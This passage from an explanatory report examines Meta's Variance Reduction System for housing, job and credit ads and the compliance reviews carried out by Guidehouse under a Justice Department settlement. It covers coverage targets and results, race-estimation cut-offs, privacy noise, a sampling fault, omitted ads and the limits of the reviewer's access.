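Housing advertisers could not adopt the method themselves, because Meta does not let them target by sex or race. Imana and colleagues propose that Meta split the budgets for them, using the same kind of demographic estimates it uses now. Splitting would be far easier for advertisers and auditors to understand, but Meta would have to give up some of its privacy protections, because it would be sorting individual users by estimated race, which it designed the current system to avoid. Meta might also face new legal risks, since researchers it cites warn that the law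 may prevent companies from using demographic characteristics directly, even to correct a disparity.

### Job, credit and financial ads

By October 26, 2023, Meta had voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads. That day, Austin announced that housing and job ads in Canada would follow by the end of the month. Meta also planned to balance audiences by age, which is especially relevant to job ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes age as a later addition to the system.

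In January 2025, Meta replaced its US credit category with a broader one for financial products and services. The marketing blogger Jon Loomer, quoting Meta's announcement, reports that the new category adds insurance, bank accounts, investment services and payment services. Imana and colleagues report that Meta planned to apply the system to these ads too. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for developers updated in May 2026, describes the targeting limits for financial ads but does not mention the system, so it does not confirm that Meta did so.

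Ebadolahi argues that protection should also cover education and health care. The paired-ad experiments give some support for including education, since both university ads had race variances above 10% without the system.

Imana and colleagues also tested whether the system worked as well for job and credit ads as it did for housing. They ran the hair-product ad under each label, targeting three audiences. Under the housing label, the audience it reached was 43–44% Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. The figure was 55–60% under the job and credit labels, and 60–65% with no label. The variance was 1 or 2 percentage points for housing but at least 13 for jobs and credit, above the 10% limit that applies to most housing ads.

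Meta removes sensitive inputs from its predictions for housing, job and credit ads, yet only the housing label brought the ad's audience close to the baseline. Removing those inputs therefore cannot explain most of the improvement in race variance in the main experiment, which supports the view that the system itself was responsible. The researchers do not report costs for the job and credit versions, so readers cannot check the cause of the cost increase in the same way.

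The test used a single ad, which was not an actual job or credit ad, on three audiences. That is too few to show how job and credit ads perform in general. Still, the difference from the housing label was large and appeared on every audience. Meta may have set looser limits for job and credit ads, or it may require fewer ads to meet them. It has not published targets for either category, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system was failing or working as Meta intended. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) have released the data from this comparison in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*, and other researchers could repeat it with more ads at little cost.

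## What Guidehouse checked and what it found

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays the fees. Companies commonly pay their own auditors, but the arrangement gives Guidehouse a commercial reason to avoid conflict with Meta. Guidehouse's published reports are a partial safeguard because they contain enough figures for outsiders to test some of its conclusions.

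Guidehouse checks whether coverage, the share of housing ads within the agreed limits of variance, meets the targets. It does not assess the model that changes bids.

### Two steps

Meta submits a compliance report every four months, and Guidehouse first tests Meta's method of calculation on synthetic data about invented users and ads. Guidehouse says it does this because data on individual users and impressions from the reporting period are not available. For its second report, it invented 1,000 housing ads and a million users, each with a surname, ZIP code and sex. Meta ran this data through its own software, and Guidehouse repeated the work independently and compared the results.

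The two companies' results sometimes differed. In that report, Meta's software placed 149,871 of the million users in the "Other" racial category, while Guidehouse's placed 157,838 there. Meta supplied analyses attributing the gap to privacy noise and differences in how the two companies had prepared the Census data, and Guidehouse accepted the explanation. In the next two reports, the totals for each group agreed to within about 0.02%. This agreement is good evidence that Meta's software applies BISG, the method of estimating race from surname and address, as intended. The comparison doesn't test whether the estimates are right, because two companies applying BISG to the same names and addresses will make the same mistakes.

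In the second step, Guidehouse uses totals from real ads to recalculate each ad's variance and then the coverage. Meta supplies one row per ad, with a disguised ID, the start and end dates, and the number of impressions for each sex and racial group in the eligible and actual audiences. In each of the first four reports, all eight coverage figures matched Meta's to one decimal place.

A match shows that Meta's arithmetic is correct, but if Meta's totals were wrong or some ads were missing, both companies would reach the same wrong answer. The synthetic tests reduce this risk by checking the software that produces the totals, but only if that software behaves the same way on live ads as in the tests. Neither step measures the effect on users, such as how many people saw housing ads or whether underserved groups saw more of them.

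### The results

The table shows coverage for estimated race at the 10% threshold, among ads with at least 300 impressions. In the first four reports, Meta came closest to missing a target on this measure.

| Report | Period | Target | Result | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | January 10 to April 30, 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 5.9 |
| October 2023 | May to August 2023 | 74.0% | 80.1% | 6.1 |
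| March 2024 | September to December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | January to April 2024 | 80.1% | 81.4% | 1.3 |
| October 2024 | May to August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 3.7 |

Meta also met the other seven targets in each of the first four reports. The margin shrank in the third report because the target rose by 6.1 points while the result rose by only 1.2. Some scores fell, including coverage for sex at the 5% threshold, which went from 86.7% in the second report to 83.8% in the third. Guidehouse still found it well above the target of 78.3%.

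The overall rise in race coverage suggests that delivery became more balanced after the system started. It does not show how much the system improved on Meta's earlier delivery, because the series has no figure from before January 2023. The rule for which ads count also changed in 2024, so the last two results are slightly less comparable with the first three.

With a margin of 1.2 points, small choices in the calculation could decide whether Meta passes. Guidehouse tested several of them.

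### The cut-off for estimating race

Guidehouse tested a 60% cut-off for assigning users to a racial group, stricter than Meta's 50%. In the first report's synthetic data, the stricter cut-off raised the average variance from 5.0% to 9.3% and lowered coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 12.9%.

The table compares Meta's 50% results, which had privacy noise, with noise-free 50% results that Guidehouse calculated for a separate test. Guidehouse itself compared Meta's 50% results with its own noise-free results at 60%. Meta's figures are identical in the two tests, so both evidently used the same synthetic ads, and the 50% results can be compared directly. The table covers the first four reports and uses ads with at least 300 impressions where Guidehouse gives separate figures for them.

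| Report | Average variance, 50% cut-off | Average variance, 60% cut-off | Coverage at 5%, 50% cut-off | Coverage at 5%, 60% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5.0% | 9.3% | 54.2% | 12.9% |
| October 2023 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| March 2024 | 5.6% | 5.4% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| June 2024 | 5.7% | 5.8% | 58.0% | 57.0% |

With the stricter cut-off, Meta's results were much worse in the first test, better in the second, and hardly different in the last two. The first result is probably due largely to the data, which covered only about 10,000 people and used impressions that Guidehouse generated at random. A stricter cut-off leaves more people without a racial label, so fewer impressions count and chance produces larger gaps. Almost a third of the ads also had a variance within one percentage point of the 5% threshold, so a small change could move many of them across it.

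For the third report, Guidehouse built more realistic data by giving the synthetic ads variances similar to those Meta had reported for real ones. But it chose the invented users' ZIP codes according to population, without regard to their surnames, whereas real people of the same race often live near one another. BISG depends on that pattern, so the synthetic data may contain far too many or too few people whose probabilities fall between 50% and 60%, the only ones the stricter cut-off affects.

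The first test is therefore not evidence that Meta would have failed with a 60% cut-off. The later tests are more reassuring, but a shift of one point would have used up most of the margin in the third report. Guidehouse upheld compliance each time because 50% is an accepted cut-off. That makes the choice defensible, but it doesn't show that the result would hold with a different cut-off. Meta could settle this by calculating coverage with both cut-offs on real ads for one reporting period.

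### Privacy noise

The random noise that Meta adds to its race totals also had its largest effect in the first test, where it raised average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. Guidehouse had Meta process the same data 30 times, and one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% although its impressions never changed. In the next three reports, noise lowered coverage at the 5% threshold by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points.

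Noise tends to raise variance because variance cannot be negative, so any error makes a perfectly matched audience look worse. Its effect on coverage is harder to predict, since noise can push some ads over a threshold and bring others back under it. From the second report on, Guidehouse examined Meta's real ads and found more of them just below each threshold than just above. It concluded that noise would reduce coverage on average and so could not explain why Meta passed. This reasoning is sound for the overall result, but a single ad's score can still be unreliable.

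### Sampling and the fault found in late 2023

Meta takes a sample of users each day instead of measuring the whole eligible audience for each ad, as its January 2023 agreement with the Justice Department allows. Guidehouse found that the samples had the same mix of sex and estimated race as the full synthetic audience.

Sampling could still change the score. In the second report's synthetic data, race coverage at the 10% threshold was 74.5% for the full audience but 78.6% with Meta's samples, so sampling made delivery look better than it was. Guidehouse traced the difference to the uneven spread of impressions among users, because of which a sample that matches the audience's mix of people may not match its mix of impressions. Meta had beaten its real target by 6.1 points in that period, so a 4.1-point error would not have changed the outcome. In the third and fourth reports, sampling slightly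 lowered coverage.

Guidehouse upheld compliance in the second report partly because it judged the samples large enough. It relied on a safeguard under which Meta's sampling software was supposed to stop rather than return fewer than 3,750 of the 5,000 users requested. While investigating the sampling results for the third report, Meta found that the live software had been returning samples below its minimum size without raising an alert, and that the live system requested 6,000 users, not the 5,000 used in the tests.

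Meta had data on the fault only for ads that ran between November 24 and December 31, 2023. About 73% of the samples for those ads were complete, and about 90% contained at least three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse considered 385 users enough to represent any audience, and more than 99.7% of the samples had at least that many. It assumed the worst for ads with smaller samples, counting them all as failures, and then scaled the effect up to the full four months. Guidehouse estimated that the fault had inflated coverage by at most 0.13 points, about a ninth of Meta's narrowest margin, and still found Meta compliant. Meta introduced replacement software on January 16, 2024.

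A minimum sample of 385 is too small for this purpose. It comes from a standard formula for surveys with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is as large as the stricter variance threshold. With a sample of that size, an ad could cross the threshold by chance. However, most samples were much larger, and random error, like privacy noise, tends to raise the measured variance, so the low minimum is unlikely to have turned a failure into a pass.

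The episode shows the limits of the synthetic tests. Guidehouse's questions led to the discovery, but Meta had to find the fault itself because only Meta could see how the live software behaved.

### The ads left out in 2024

On May 8, 2024, Meta told Guidehouse that it had left 30,063 housing ads out of the coverage calculation. Advertisers had given these ads more than one special label, such as housing and credit. The Variance Reduction System had adjusted the delivery of these ads, but they did not count toward the targets.

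Meta's compliance report of May 30 still excluded the missing ads, so Guidehouse recalculated coverage with them included. Race coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 81.4% to 80.5%, only 0.4 points above the target. The other seven figures also fell but stayed above their targets. The drop means the omitted ads had performed worse than the rest. Guidehouse still found Meta compliant because it met the targets with or without those ads.

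Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly until Guidehouse added 30,063 ads that were missing from Meta's totals. Recalculating those totals could not have revealed the omission.

Guidehouse also looked for impressions missing from the calculation because Meta did not know a user's sex or could not estimate their race, by comparing the number of impressions counted for sex with the number counted for race. In the first three reports, the two totals differed by more than 20% for fewer than 1% of ads. Guidehouse considered this harmless in the second report because Meta's margins exceeded one point and most of the affected ads had already failed both thresholds. In the fourth report, the totals for the eligible audience differed by more than 20% for about 1.2% of ads. This time Guidehouse counted the affected ads as failures and found that the largest possible combined effect of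 the missing impressions, the missing ads and the undersampling was smaller than Meta's margin.

That check detects only large mismatches. It would miss an ad that lost 15% of its impressions from the race calculation, or one that lost the same number from both calculations. It also doesn't measure how fairly Meta delivered ads to users whose race or sex was unknown.

### Criticism of the reviewer's access

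Imana and colleagues criticize the review because Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal systems, runs no test ads and does not see what ads cost. John Albert raised similar concerns in 2023, writing for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Guidehouse's own account of its method supports much of this criticism. The data Guidehouse receives on real ads include impressions but not costs or the number of people reached, and neither step of its review involves placing ads on Meta's platforms.

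The settlement partly explains why the cost data are missing. It requires the reviewer to verify coverage, which Guidehouse can do without knowing an ad's cost, so the omission is a flaw in the targets more than in Guidehouse's work. The gap is still serious because the paired-ad experiments found higher costs and lower reach under the housing label, and Meta could meet every target while both got worse.

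The lack of internal access is harder to defend, because coverage depends on totals that only Meta can check. Some of the limits come from Meta's privacy protections and data storage. Guidehouse notes that the full eligible audience for an ad exists only briefly before Meta samples it, so a reviewer could not reconstruct it months later. But Guidehouse could observe the calculation for a random selection of ads while they were running. The settlement requires Meta to supply the information needed for verification, which could reasonably include this access.

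Test ads would also provide a check that does not rely on Meta's totals. They would be cheap, as the paired-ad experiments showed. They could reveal a large discrepancy between Meta's figures and actual delivery, but they could not replace the coverage calculation, because a few dozen ads cannot represent all housing ads on the platforms.

The coverage figures also leave out housing ads that the advertiser did not label and Meta failed to recognize. Meta must regularly tell the Justice Department and Guidehouse how many such errors it finds in a sample of ads. Guidehouse's first report lists this duty but does not include the error counts, so readers cannot tell what share of housing ads the figures leave out.

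### Oversight after the fifth report

The public record contains little about the reviews after 2024. As of December 2025, the Justice Department's web page for the case listed five reports. According to the page, Guidehouse updated the fifth on December 19, 2024. The page does not explain what changed, so it is unclear whether the update affected any results or only the surrounding text.

On the usual schedule, Guidehouse would have issued three more reports by December 2025, covering the periods that ended in December 2024, April 2025 and August 2025. None of these reports is on the page, so it does not show whether Meta met its targets after August 2024. The reviews may have continued without the department posting the reports.

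In *Letter to the Hon. John G. Koeltl*, government lawyers Blain, Kennedy and Poscablo (2023) told the court that the settlement's term was due to end on June 27, 2026. Because the letter was written in 2023, it cannot show whether the court's oversight ended that day, whether Meta complied until then, or whether Meta still runs the system. If the term ended as planned, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer, and any continued use on housing ads is voluntary, as it always was for job and credit ads.
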